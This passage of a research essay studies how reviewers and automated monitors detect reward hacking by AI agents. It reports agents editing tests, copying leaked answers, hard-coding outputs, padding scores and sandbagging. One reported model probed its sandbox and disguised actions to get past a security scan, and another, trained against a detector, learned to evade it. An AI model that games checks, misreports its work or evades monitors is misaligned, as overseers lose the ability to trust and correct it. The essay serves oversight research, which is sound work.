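So far every run has had the same chance of review. Auditors rarely work that way when some items matter more than others. The AICPA describes a company that has added $2 million of fixed assets. Five large additions account for $1.6 million, and 400 small ones make up the rest. The auditor might examine all five large additions, which are about 1 percent of the items but 80 percent of the money, and then decide whether the others need sampling. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should likewise examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting some sampling risk.

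Applied to agents, this rule makes rare, expensive cheating much more likely to be caught. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a day and can review 100, that 50 of the runs touch its payments system, and that reviewers catch 80 percent of the cheating in the runs they read. If they pick runs at random, they have a 0.8 percent chance of catching a faked payments test. If they read all 50 payments runs and pick the other 50 at random from the remaining 9,950, that chance rises to 80 percent. The chance of catching a cheat elsewhere falls from 0.8 to 0.4 percent, which seems an acceptable loss.

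Familiarity helps sampling most when reviewers use it to rank runs by how likely they are to contain cheating. A simple program can pick out runs in which the agent edited a test file, used `--no-verify` or claimed success without running a test. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 runs contain a cheat, and these signs mark 200 runs, including 60 of the 100. Reviewers can then expect to catch about 24 cheats by reading 100 of the marked runs, compared with 0.8 by reading 100 runs at random. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour and suggests using automated tools to choose which transcripts people should read first.

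In this example the other 40 cheats are in runs that nobody marked, so reviewers who read only marked runs would never see them and would have no way to learn that their list of signs was incomplete. A company therefore has reason to review some runs at random, even though random review will find fewer cheats per hour. Random review also gives a less biased estimate of how common cheating is, because the cheating rate among marked runs is bound to be higher than the overall rate.

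### What searches of benchmark logs have found

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, describe a language-model tool that searched the centre's old logs for cheating on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. As a lower bound, agents had succeeded by cheating in 0.3 percent of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real faults in open-source software, the figures were 0.1 percent for looking up the answer and 0.2 percent for gaming the tests. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a known security flaw, the figure was 4.8 percent, because several models had crashed the target server.

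A small random check would probably have missed the cheating on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 tasks, or about 2,490 runs. In two of them, OpenAI's o3 found a newer version of the code and read how someone else had fixed the fault. Someone who read 100 of these logs at random, and recognised any cheating in them, would have had an 8 percent chance of finding at least one of the two cases. For a 95 percent chance, they would have had to read about 1,930 logs, by Rivest's formula for samples without repeats. On CVE-Bench, reading 100 logs would have given about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one cheat.

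CAISI also found that failed attempts were much more common than successful cheats. All 14 models on one of its charts had tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench challenge, and none had succeeded. Agents had also edited test files on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the scoring system restores the tests before grading. Because failures are more common, a reviewer who records them may learn of an agent's habits from a small sample before any attempt succeeds.

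CAISI warned that its tool might have missed cases. A larger count from a later search would not by itself show how many, because the two searches might cover different logs. CAISI searched logs it had collected for other purposes, and the models and number of attempts varied between benchmarks. Suppose another team found three times as many cheats on the same benchmarks. This would mean CAISI had found at most a third of the cheats if both teams had searched the same logs. With different logs, the larger count could reflect more cheating or more runs as well as a better search.

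Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes several cases of cheating that got past ordinary checks on a public benchmark. The Terminal-Bench team had fixed checks for misconfigured submissions and relied on outside users to spot cheating afterwards. Those users found that one company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent's program. Another had uploaded the test folder for each task, by accident according to the company. A third company's agent had repeatedly downloaded solutions from the internet and copied them into its own instruction file. When the answers come with the agent's setup, as with the uploaded test folders, the same fault is present in run after run, so reading one run carefully could expose it and reading a hundred would add little.

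The team has since decided to require trajectories for every passing attempt and to have an AI judge read them all. This raises f to 1 for the attempts that affect the ranking, so the share of cheats that get through is 1 − r.

To measure r, two reviewers could search the same logs independently. Suppose one finds 12 cases and the other finds 30, with nine on both lists. The second reviewer found nine of the first one's 12, which suggests a recall of 75 percent and a total of about 40 cases. By the same reasoning, the first reviewer's recall was 30 percent. The estimate of the total will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same disguises, as two copies of one language model very likely would.

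## How well automated monitors recognise known cheats

The calculations so far have mostly assumed a recall of 80 percent. An automated monitor's actual recall depends on how much of a run it can see and whether anyone has told it about the cheat. Published results range from almost perfect to below 50 percent.

### Five kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a fixed rule that checks the log of an agent's commands and file changes and returns a yes or no. A held-out test runs the finished program on inputs the agent has not seen and returns a pass or fail.

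A language-model judge reads just the final program or the whole trajectory and returns a verdict or a suspicion score, usually with an explanation. Unlike a rule, a judge can in principle recognise a trick that nobody has described to it.

Some detectors use evidence from the host system, the software that starts the agent's sandbox, sets its permissions and runs the grader. The host can record facts that aren't in the agent's transcript, such as which files the grader read. The detector compares this record with what the task allows and returns a verdict on the run.

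Other detectors use activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it writes. A probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples, converts these numbers into a score. Probes require access to the model's internals, which companies that pay to use someone else's model normally don't have.

### Judging short programs

Gabor and colleagues used contest problems, which are an easy setting for a detector because the whole solution fits in one file. Their rule against changing the test files flagged six runs, all by Google's Gemini CLI. In five of them, the agent had deleted the test script after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it had rewritten the test script and removed the time limit. All six submitted programs were correct, so the rule worked as designed but found no wrong programs.

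Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacks, and three relied on guesswork, such as a fixed answer for every large input. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or overlooked an unusual case. The held-out tests also missed three shortcuts that Claude Code took on one problem, because the test cases for that problem happened to suit the shortcut.

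The language-model judges read the problem statement and the final program. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, and held-out tests added very little to what the judges found. But only 12 of the 308 programs in the comparison involved reward hacking, and only four of those came from problems with sound tests. A judge that catches four out of four could still have a miss rate of up to about 53 percent, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Apart from some spot checks, people read only the programs that a detector had flagged, so a cheat that every detector missed would probably have been counted as honest.

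GPT-5, acting as the judge, missed two cases in which a test's expected answer was wrong and the agent had written code to match it. GPT-5 hadn't seen the tests, so the code looked like an ordinary mistake. Showing it the tests might have prevented both misses.

### Full trajectories, with and without the reasoning

Studies of longer runs usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen cheating run a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

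*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 331 benchmark tasks that agents could pass without doing the intended work. The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for such shortcuts, and obtained 3,632 successful hacks. Most of these passed the tests with solutions that contained no meaningful logic. GPT-5.4 gave each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the researchers compared the hacks with 2,352 runs in which agents solved the tasks legitimately.

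| What the judge saw of each hack | AUC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, commands and outputs | 0.97 | 82% |
| The same, with mentions of hacking edited out | 0.95 | 62% |
| Commands and outputs only | 0.92 | 44% |

Removing the reasoning lowered the AUC only slightly, but the share of hacks the judge missed rose from 18 to 56 percent. The AUC averages over every threshold, including ones that would flag far more honest runs than anyone could review, so it can stay high even when the judge catches far fewer hacks at a usable threshold. Detection fell most for hacks that resemble legitimate work, such as a trivial method that happens to pass.

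The legitimate runs have the same average score in all three comparisons, which suggests that Bercovich and colleagues removed the reasoning only from the hacks. A company that couldn't see its agents' reasoning would be missing it from honest runs too, which might change the judge's scores for those runs. So 44 percent is a rough guide to the share of hacks the judge would catch in practice.

METR found that the agents' reasoning mattered much less in MALT, a collection that includes 103 runs in which agents cheated without any prompting and 1,014 that people had confirmed as benign. The best monitors had an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking. At a 5 percent false positive rate, the best monitors caught 80 to 90 percent of bad runs, whether or not METR had altered the reasoning to make it harder to follow. METR suspects that reasoning adds little because this kind of cheating is visible in the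 code. For example, one agent that had to make a training script run faster skipped the training and linked to the original model as if that were the result. The command that created the link is enough to reveal the cheating.

Results on MALT probably overstate how well monitors detect cheating, though. METR found the cheating partly by looking for abnormal scores and partly by searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", so an agent that cheated without using such words and got an ordinary score was less likely to be included. METR says that good performance on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks.

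### A wider range of cheats

A monitor that is good at catching edited tests may be bad at catching other cheats. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a benchmark that covers 54 types of reward hack. It has 517 conversations between users and coding agents, of which 249 are benign. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers reviewed them.

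The best monitor, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when it judged each conversation alone and 63 percent when it could compare several. These are macro F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for each class, hacked and benign, and average the two results, so they are not the share of hacks caught. A monitor that flagged nothing in the full set would score about 33 percent, and one that tossed a coin would score about 50. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when it judged conversations alone, but it missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 percentage points when it could compare ten conversations.

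Comparing conversations in a group worked better when most of them were benign, which is encouraging because most real runs are honest. Once the monitors had flagged a conversation, they were fairly good at identifying edited tests and code tailored to particular test cases, with scores of 0.6 to 0.95. They scored only 0 to 0.4 for leaked information, misuse of tools and manipulation of style. Familiar cheating with tests is therefore among the easier kinds to identify, although the overall result is poor.

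When monitors missed a hack, they had often given too much weight to the user's reaction. They tended to treat a shortcut as legitimate if the user accepted the work or the agent openly described what it had done. A second monitor may not help much, because the leading models usually reach the same verdicts. Deshpande and colleagues found that the three best models agreed with one another on about 91 percent of verdicts, while a single model agreed with itself on about 90 percent when rerun.

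### Facts that the transcript leaves out

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Another agent solved the same task honestly and received the same score, so neither the score nor the grader's tests could distinguish the two.

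BenchShield records events on the host system and returns one of four verdicts: the run was clean, the task had a weakness that the agent didn't use, the agent cheated, or the evidence is insufficient. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 144 runs. It caught 50 of 60 exploits and wrongly reported cheating in three of 84 honest runs. Their headline accuracy of 96 percent leaves out 18 runs on which BenchShield gave no verdict. Counting those runs as failures lowers it to 84 percent.

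The researchers also gave a language model the task description, the agent's transcript and the outcome, without any evidence from the host. It classified only 36 percent of a few dozen runs correctly, missing 65 percent of the reward hacking and flagging 62.5 percent of the honest runs.

Host records also have gaps. One agent, asked to generate movements for a two-legged robot, submitted a program that reduced the robot's mass to almost nothing in the grader's files, so that nearly any movement would pass. The host record contained no forbidden action by the agent because the change happened when the grader ran the program. BenchShield caught this case only because a language model also examined the submitted code. A full check, including this step, cost $5 to $10 per run.

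### Why Terminal Wrench and BenchShield disagree

Judges that read transcripts look useful in Terminal Wrench but worthless in BenchShield. Terminal Wrench reports AUC and BenchShield reports accuracy, but a rough conversion is possible. If half of the runs were hacks and the Terminal Wrench judge were set to a 5 percent false positive rate, it would be right about 89 percent of the time when it could read the agent's reasoning and about 70 percent when it couldn't. BenchShield's transcript reader was right 36 percent of the time.

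The studies count different things as cheating. In Terminal Wrench, the agents were told to hack, and the comparison used only hacks that worked. BenchShield also counts failed attempts, such as altering a file that the grader ignored. Its corpus includes cheating that agents began without being told to, typically more than halfway through a run and after much honest work.

The honest runs also differ. Those in Terminal Wrench were all successful solutions, which gave a judge little reason for suspicion. BenchShield drew 456 trajectories from more than 31,000 public runs, and 69 percent of these contained reward hacking. That is far above any rate in ordinary use, so people had probably picked out runs that looked suspicious, and the honest ones may be those that turned out to be clean on closer inspection. This would help explain how a judge could do worse than chance, since a judge that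 went by appearances would flag those honest runs.

The third difference is that the people who labelled BenchShield's runs could consult the grader's code and the record of how it produced the score, while the transcript reader could not. But the Terminal Wrench judge saw only commands and outputs, and it still ranked hacks above legitimate runs 92 percent of the time. So the choice of cases probably explains more of the disagreement than the missing evidence does. Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that a trajectory alone doesn't carry enough signal for reliable detection is too broad. It holds for cheats that depend on what the grader did with a file, but much less for an agent that submits an empty program.

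### Reading the model's activations

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as it solved programming-contest problems. They collected 173,561 runs and had GPT-5.4 check most of them for test tampering, hard-coded outputs, special treatment of visible inputs and ways around the evaluation. Combined with 22 simple features of the final files, the probes had an average AUC of 0.997 when comparing runs on the same problem. The combination caught 99 percent of shortcuts at a 1 percent false positive rate and added about 8 milliseconds per run.

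The 22 features alone had an AUC of 0.985. Qwen3-8B itself scored 0.785 when the researchers asked it to act as a judge. For well-defined tricks, a simple program that checks for the right signs can therefore do almost as well as a probe and much better than a small judge. The figures are probably a little high, because GPT-5.4 was given some of the same features when it labelled the runs. The researchers also trained and tested the detectors on the same kinds of shortcut, so the result doesn't show how well the detectors would find kinds missing from the training data.

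Jiang and colleagues also compared detectors trained on all shortcut attempts with detectors trained only on attempts that had fooled the grader. Where agents could edit the tests, 2,478 runs contained an attempt, but only 333 contained a successful one. Detectors trained only on the successes learned to classify failed attempts as honest. Their AUC for detecting attempts fell to between 0.13 and 0.65, so most of them tended to rank cheating runs below honest ones. A company could easily make this mistake by training a monitor on past incidents, because failed attempts seldom become incidents.

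A detector can also stop working if developers use it in training. In one experiment, researchers penalised Qwen3-8B whenever a detector based on word frequencies flagged its code. By step 240, the detector's AUC had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14. The model still cheated in familiar ways, but it had largely stopped writing comments in its code and no longer showed the surface signs the detector relied on. The detector now scored 339 of 344 shortcuts as innocent, while a probe not used in the training still flagged 96 percent of them.

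### Cheating and honest failure

Monitors in everyday use see many honest failures, and some of these produce the same misleading score as a cheat. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task to test whether monitors can tell the two apart. The agent must match four customer orders with delivery records and write down what arrived. Its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can raise the score by removing an unfinished order from the list or by marking an order complete without doing the work.

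Suppose the list has six orders. One agent processes all six but gets three wrong. Another processes only three, all correctly. Both mark all six complete, so both score 100 percent with half of the work done correctly. To label such runs, Kezendirane replayed the recorded actions and then undid the suspected trick. Clearing the marks that have no recorded work behind them lowers the second agent's score to 50 percent, so that agent had inflated its score. The first agent has recorded work behind every mark, so its score stays the same and the run counts as an honest failure.

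Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, attempted the task 60 times without encouragement to cheat. Fourteen runs included an exploit attempt, 35 were honest failures and nine were honest successes. The other two, whose only attempt was a different trick that had failed, were left out. Kezendirane fixed the criteria for success before collecting the data, then gave several monitors the same records. Some prompts limited manipulation to two listed actions. Others defined it as anything that raises the score without real progress, and gave the same two actions as examples.

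| Monitor | Exploit attempts flagged (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, broad definition | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, broad definition | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two listed actions only | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, two listed actions only | 2 | 4 | 0.57 |

The AUC here measures how well a monitor separates exploit attempts from honest failures, counting only failures that left the score above the real progress. Rewording the 8B monitor's prompt reduced one kind of error but increased another. Gemini raised few false alarms with every prompt, and it was also much better at the task itself.

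The rules' perfect recall was to be expected, because they implement the same two definitions that Kezendirane used to label the exploits. Still, an overseer who can describe a trick exactly and has a complete log may not need a language model to find it. Gemini's result is uncertain because there were only 14 exploits. The 95 percent interval is 39 to 84 percent for its recall and 0.66 to 0.93 for its AUC. When the log had no extra notes on how each action had changed the list, Gemini caught 11 of the 14 exploits but flagged three honest failures.

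A larger experiment suggests that the 8B monitor was reacting to something other than misleading scores. Using the narrow definition, the monitor flagged 48 percent of the failures and 35 percent of the successes among 275 honest runs by a smaller agent. Nearly all of those failures had scores below the agent's real progress because it had not marked finished work as complete.

### An exploit that nobody had named

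Kezendirane also tested a trick that neither the rules nor any of the prompts mentioned. For example, an agent that has finished two of its four orders has a score of 50 percent. If it adds two orders from another batch and completes them properly, its score rises to four out of six, or 67 percent, even though it has made no further progress on the required work.

Gemini caught all ten scripted examples of the two known exploits but none of five examples of this padding. In a second round with 25 new examples of padding, it again flagged none, whatever the prompt, although 82 of its 100 explanations mentioned the agent's work on orders outside the task. Padding clearly counts as manipulation under the broad definition, but Gemini treated it as a sign of an incomplete task. With that definition and the plain log, it flagged seven of 25 honest failures.

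The 8B monitor, given the plain log and the narrow definition, flagged all 25 cheats and none of the honest failures. However, every explanation it produced described the agent as removing required orders from the list, when the agent had added some. A reviewer who followed up a flag would look for a missing order, find all four still there, and might well dismiss a correct alarm. When the monitor also received notes on each change, it flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures as well.

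A single script produced all 25 examples, so they are near-copies. They are good evidence that this monitor misses this trick, but not of how many other unnamed tricks it would miss. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is also a lightweight model, and it ran with minimal reasoning. A stronger model might have made the connection, and so might the same model if it had to recalculate the score without the added orders, but Kezendirane tested neither.

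People have long padded totals with easy items. A school can raise its overall pass rate by entering pupils for easier exams, and any auditor would understand the trick at once. That familiarity did not help the monitor. With the other two exploits, it helped that someone had put them on the list.

### When the list runs out

A monitor may also struggle with a new version of a listed trick. Kezendirane cites Li and colleagues (2026), who found that monitors trained on cheating that researchers had prompted often failed to catch cheating that arose during an agent's training. This is a reason to discount results such as Terminal Wrench's, where every hack followed an instruction.

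False reports are among the oldest cheats, but they are also hard to recognise, because an honest agent can wrongly believe that it has finished. According to Kezendirane, Advani (2026) tested judges on agents that claimed success when they had failed. No judge had an AUC above 0.65 on one benchmark or 0.54 on another, and the judges relied on signs such as confident closing language. Narrower questions are easier, such as the one given to Transluce's judge, which had to check whether an agent that said "all tests pass" had run a test command. That is close to applying a fixed rule.

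Because recall differs so much between listed and unlisted tricks, a monitor's overall recall depends on the share of each. Suppose agents cheat 1,000 times, 900 times with listed tricks and 100 times with unlisted ones, and the monitor catches 95 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second. It catches 860 cases, so its recall is 86 percent. If the company then makes the listed tricks harder to use, and agents use them only 90 times, the monitor catches about 90 of 190 cases. Its recall falls to 48 percent, even though the number of missed cases also falls, from 140 to about 100, almost all of which involve unlisted tricks.

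Tuning the monitor further on the listed tricks would help it catch at most four or five more cases. Finding one common unlisted trick could help far more, because the fix may be very simple. In Kezendirane's task, a rule that flagged any added order that wasn't one of the required four would have caught all 25 cases of padding.

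## Long runs, where the evidence is spread out

A monitor that recognises a trick in a short record may miss it in a long one. Long runs can make familiar cheating harder to control in three ways. They give the agent more chances to cheat, they can spread the evidence over many steps that each look innocent, and they give the monitor more to read, which may make it less reliable. A company could have any of these problems without the others, and each needs a different remedy.

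### More chances to cheat

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 software projects, such as writing a C compiler or building a copy of the chat program Slack, with time limits of two to ten hours. They ran each of 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each project, for a total of 1,300 runs, and used a language model to check the records for cheating. In 13.8 percent of runs, the agent took at least one step towards a cheat, such as probing the program that would grade its work. In 132 runs (10.2 percent), it submitted work that contained a clear cheat, but none of these submissions earned a passing score.

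These rates don't show that length causes cheating, because Desai and colleagues had no short versions of the same projects for comparison. The choice of model clearly mattered. On the same projects, GPT-5.5 submitted a cheat in 26 percent of its 200 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5 percent of its 200.

The point in a run at which cheating starts is more informative. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 57 research runs in which agents had cheated without being told to. They could identify the first step that showed cheating in 51 of the runs. The median first step came 71 percent of the way through the run, and 30 of the 51 came in the final third. About half followed something the agent had come across, such as exposed answers or a lax scoring rule. The runs were limited to 40 steps or one hour, so the 71 percent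 figure may not hold for runs that last for days.

Once an agent has cheated, it tends to continue. In an experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games and a way to find the hidden solution. Three models each played 20 of these ten-game runs. They often needed several games to discover the shortcut, but a model that had used it once was almost certain to use it again. Two other models never cheated in this setting.

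A cheating rate measured on short runs may therefore be too low for long ones, since a short run can end before the agent finds the shortcut. The jump in cheating that Thaman found at the fifth linked task fits this pattern. Forgetting may add to the problem, since OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early experiments agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. If the prohibition was a large part of the reason, an agent that loses track of it after several hours could cheat much more than one that has just read it.

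### Larger programs and wider gaps

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, seem at first to show directly that longer tasks mean more cheating. They asked agents to write 30 programs, ranging from a small file parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). The agents could see one set of tests, which check each feature separately. A held-out set checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test asks for all three in one query. The written specification already requires this, so a correct program passes both sets. The measure is a simple difference:

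gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Zhao and colleagues call this the reward hacking gap. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever the size of the program, but the gap grew with size. At the 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeds, it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length was a rough guide, however, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

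Some of the gap between visible and held-out scores is clearly cheating. One agent's C compiler was a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to stored answers. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. But Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by what had gone wrong and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones because its row-grouping code could not find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this agent was not deliberately hacking, but its 65-point gap still counts in full towards the trend.

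Weaker models had wider gaps, as one would expect if the gap mostly reflects ability. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler under continuous human supervision, for a different set of tests, and it also had a gap of 14.5 points. The compiler worked, but it accepted many invalid programs, which its own tests had never covered.

SpecBench therefore supports the claim that passing tests are weaker evidence of quality for a large program than for a small one, but not the claim that longer tasks mean more cheating. That may worry a software company just as much as more cheating would, but it calls for a different remedy. In most of these runs, a monitor that searched the trajectory for a dishonest step would find nothing, because there was none, but tests that combine features would expose the fault whether or not the agent had cheated.

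The compiler case also shows how longer runs could increase cheating even if the agent's own tendency to cheat stayed the same. The agent worked inside a search program that repeatedly produced new versions and built on the one with the best visible score. An earlier version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search program selected the table instead because the table scored higher. Suppose each version has a 1 percent chance of being a cheat that outscores every honest version. After 100 versions, the chance that the search has picked a cheat is 63 percent.

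An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, varied the number of steps on the same tasks. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a better result on the isolated speed test was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a faster realistic workload. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. Task size cannot explain this increase. Cheating may explain part of it, but so may honest improvements that helped only in the isolated test, because the study counted both as reward hacking.

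### Steps that look innocent one at a time

In July 2026 OpenAI described what happened when its staff tried out a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. During one evaluation, it was told to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's own rules asked for a public submission. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then followed the benchmark's rules. On another task it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security scan blocked the attempt, the model disguised its actions so that the scan no longer detected them.

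The second case is partly familiar cheating, since copying someone else's answers is an old trick. The company's existing controls checked one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and referring sensitive ones to the user. A model that works for hours can learn what such controls miss and then reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that are each allowed.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It then wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to follow its instructions for longer, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory as it grows for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user to review it, and the user can resume the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI then restored limited internal access.

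The only evidence that this worked comes from OpenAI. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, but gives no figures. The model doesn't always behave the same way in a replay, and several safeguards had changed at once, so the test can't show how much the new monitor contributed. OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. One of them was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access returned, but it might not have seen circumventions that the monitor missed.

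In the case of the private solutions, the model wrote openly, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was working around the scan. A control that checked only the next action would have missed these admissions, which anyone reading the whole record would have found. The incident is a good argument for monitoring whole trajectories, but it doesn't much help us judge whether a monitor can piece together evidence when each piece is harmless on its own.

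Research on deliberate attacks provides harder cases of that kind. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) cites work in which a tracker, used within a group of monitors, followed suspicious changes from one pull request to the next and reduced the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93 to 47 percent. Monitors that only saw more of the history did considerably worse.

Many familiar cheats are not spread out like this. An edited test file looks suspicious by itself. A monitor has to search the whole record to expose a false "all tests pass", but it is clear what to look for.

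### One command among hundreds

Li and colleagues built HackBench to test whether monitors can identify the exact commands that make up a cheat in a long research run. In 41 of its 169 runs, the agent cheated on its own, and in the other 128 the researchers added the cheating to an honest run. The record of a typical run has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a cheat. The monitor reads the record and returns the numbers of the commands it flags as cheating.

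| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3 |

Precision and recall here refer to commands, not whole runs. F1 again combines the two and is averaged over the runs. The table shows the three best of the eight monitors and the worst one.

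The best score is 65 out of 100, but the task is stricter than most overseers need. If a run contains one cheating command and the monitor names that command and one innocent one, its F1 for the run is 67, even though it has usefully cut the commands a person has to check from 264 to two. A monitor that names only a neighbouring command gets zero, although it might still have led a reviewer to the right place. But every run in HackBench contains cheating, so the scores don't measure how often these monitors would flag an honest run. HackBench also has no short runs for comparison, so we can't tell from it how much of the difficulty comes from length.

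In May 2026, other researchers directly tested how transcript length affects monitoring. Frontier models acting as monitors missed dangerous actions more often in very long transcripts, 2 to 30 times as often in one test. Changes to the monitor's prompt partly restored its performance.

Another remedy is to divide the record into pieces. In a small experiment, researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini 553 transcripts from METR's MALT collection. Of these, 293 were benign and the rest were examples of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The model scored each transcript once as a whole and once in chunks of 20 messages, with the highest chunk score counting as the result. Of the sandbagging cases that the whole-transcript reading missed, reading in chunks caught about 93 percent of those where an agent had solved only part of a problem, about 86 percent of those where it had pretended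 to be a weaker model, and about 45 percent of those where it had refused to do the work. Reading in chunks missed only one case that the whole-transcript reading had caught, and it raised no false alarms.

None of the transcripts had more than 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and GPT-4.1 mini can process about a million at once, so its input limit can't explain the misses. Length may not be the main explanation either, because chunks also worked better on the shorter transcripts. Asking a monitor about a few messages at a time may make it examine each one more closely. Neither method caught any of the 70 transcripts in two further categories, which included agents that gave up early. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about cheating, since all its bad cases were sandbagging. Li and colleagues did look for cheating, and in a pilot study,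 dividing transcripts into eight chunks gave the highest recall of the methods they tried.

Monitoring a long run in chunks works well for cheating whose evidence is all in one place. But a monitor that sees only the last 20 messages can't tell whether the claim "all tests pass" is false, because the agent may have run the tests 500 messages earlier. Someone who relies on chunks alone would have to either trust all such claims or question all of them.

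### What a long run leaves behind

A good reply to these worries is that a long run also leaves more traces and gives an overseer more points at which to check. The review experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this. They let agents cheat on research tasks and confirmed 505 cases. A panel of language models that saw only the submitted code and the reported score missed 33 of them. When a reviewer read the full trajectories of those 33, only 12 still passed. Those 12 tended to look like ordinary research choices, and three may not have been cheating at all. However, these runs were again at most 40 steps long, so they are better evidence that reading the full record helps than that a longer record does.

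The runs in SWE-Marathon were much longer. The benchmark's defences, which included hidden tests, restrictions on internet access and checks for known shortcuts, stopped all 132 submitted cheats that the audit found. Desai and colleagues describe their cheating rates as lower bounds, because a cheat that left no trace in the record and set off no check would have counted as honest work. For the same reason, the perfect result covers only cheats that could be detected.

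The records are also shorter than they seem from the usual figures. The SWE-Marathon runs used an average of 27.2 million tokens, but most of that was text the model had already seen, because the software sends the instructions and earlier output back to the model at every step. The models wrote about 150,000 tokens per run on average. A monitor also has to read the output of the agent's commands, but needs to read each piece only once.

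An agent that repeats a cheat within a run also gives the monitor several chances to catch it, but only if some of the steps look suspicious on their own. If every step looks harmless, a monitor that judges them one at a time has almost no chance of recognising any of them, however many there are.

Checking at more points can also greatly increase how much the monitor has to read. Suppose it rereads the run from the beginning after every 100 steps. In a run of 10,000 steps, its 100 readings cover 505,000 steps in total, about 50 times the length of the run. In a run of 1,000 steps, the total is only 5.5 times the length. If the monitor reads just the new steps each time, it reads each step only once, but it can't take earlier steps into account unless it keeps notes.

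This trade-off is avoidable when the tricks are familiar, which may be the greatest benefit of familiarity in long runs. A simple program with fixed rules can list every change to a test file and every test command as reliably in a run of 10,000 steps as in a run of ten. A language model can then compare that short list with the agent's final report, so the length of the run hardly matters. This works only for tricks that somebody has thought to check for, so it would have been of little use against a model that spent an hour looking for a new way out of its sandbox.

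It also helps that cheating starts late. A faked test normally does no harm until someone accepts the work, so one careful reading of the record just before then would be soon enough. But some actions take effect during the run. When OpenAI's model published its results, the company quickly closed the submission, but several other participants had already seen the method and went on to use it in their own entries.

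## False alarms, follow-up and delay when monitors read everything

A company that has a machine read every run doesn't need to worry about sample size. But a flag doesn't stop anything until someone decides whether it is right and acts on it, which takes time and staff.

The main public example is OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its employees use. In March 2026 the company said it monitored 99.9 percent of this traffic and had covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months.

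### From the record to the response

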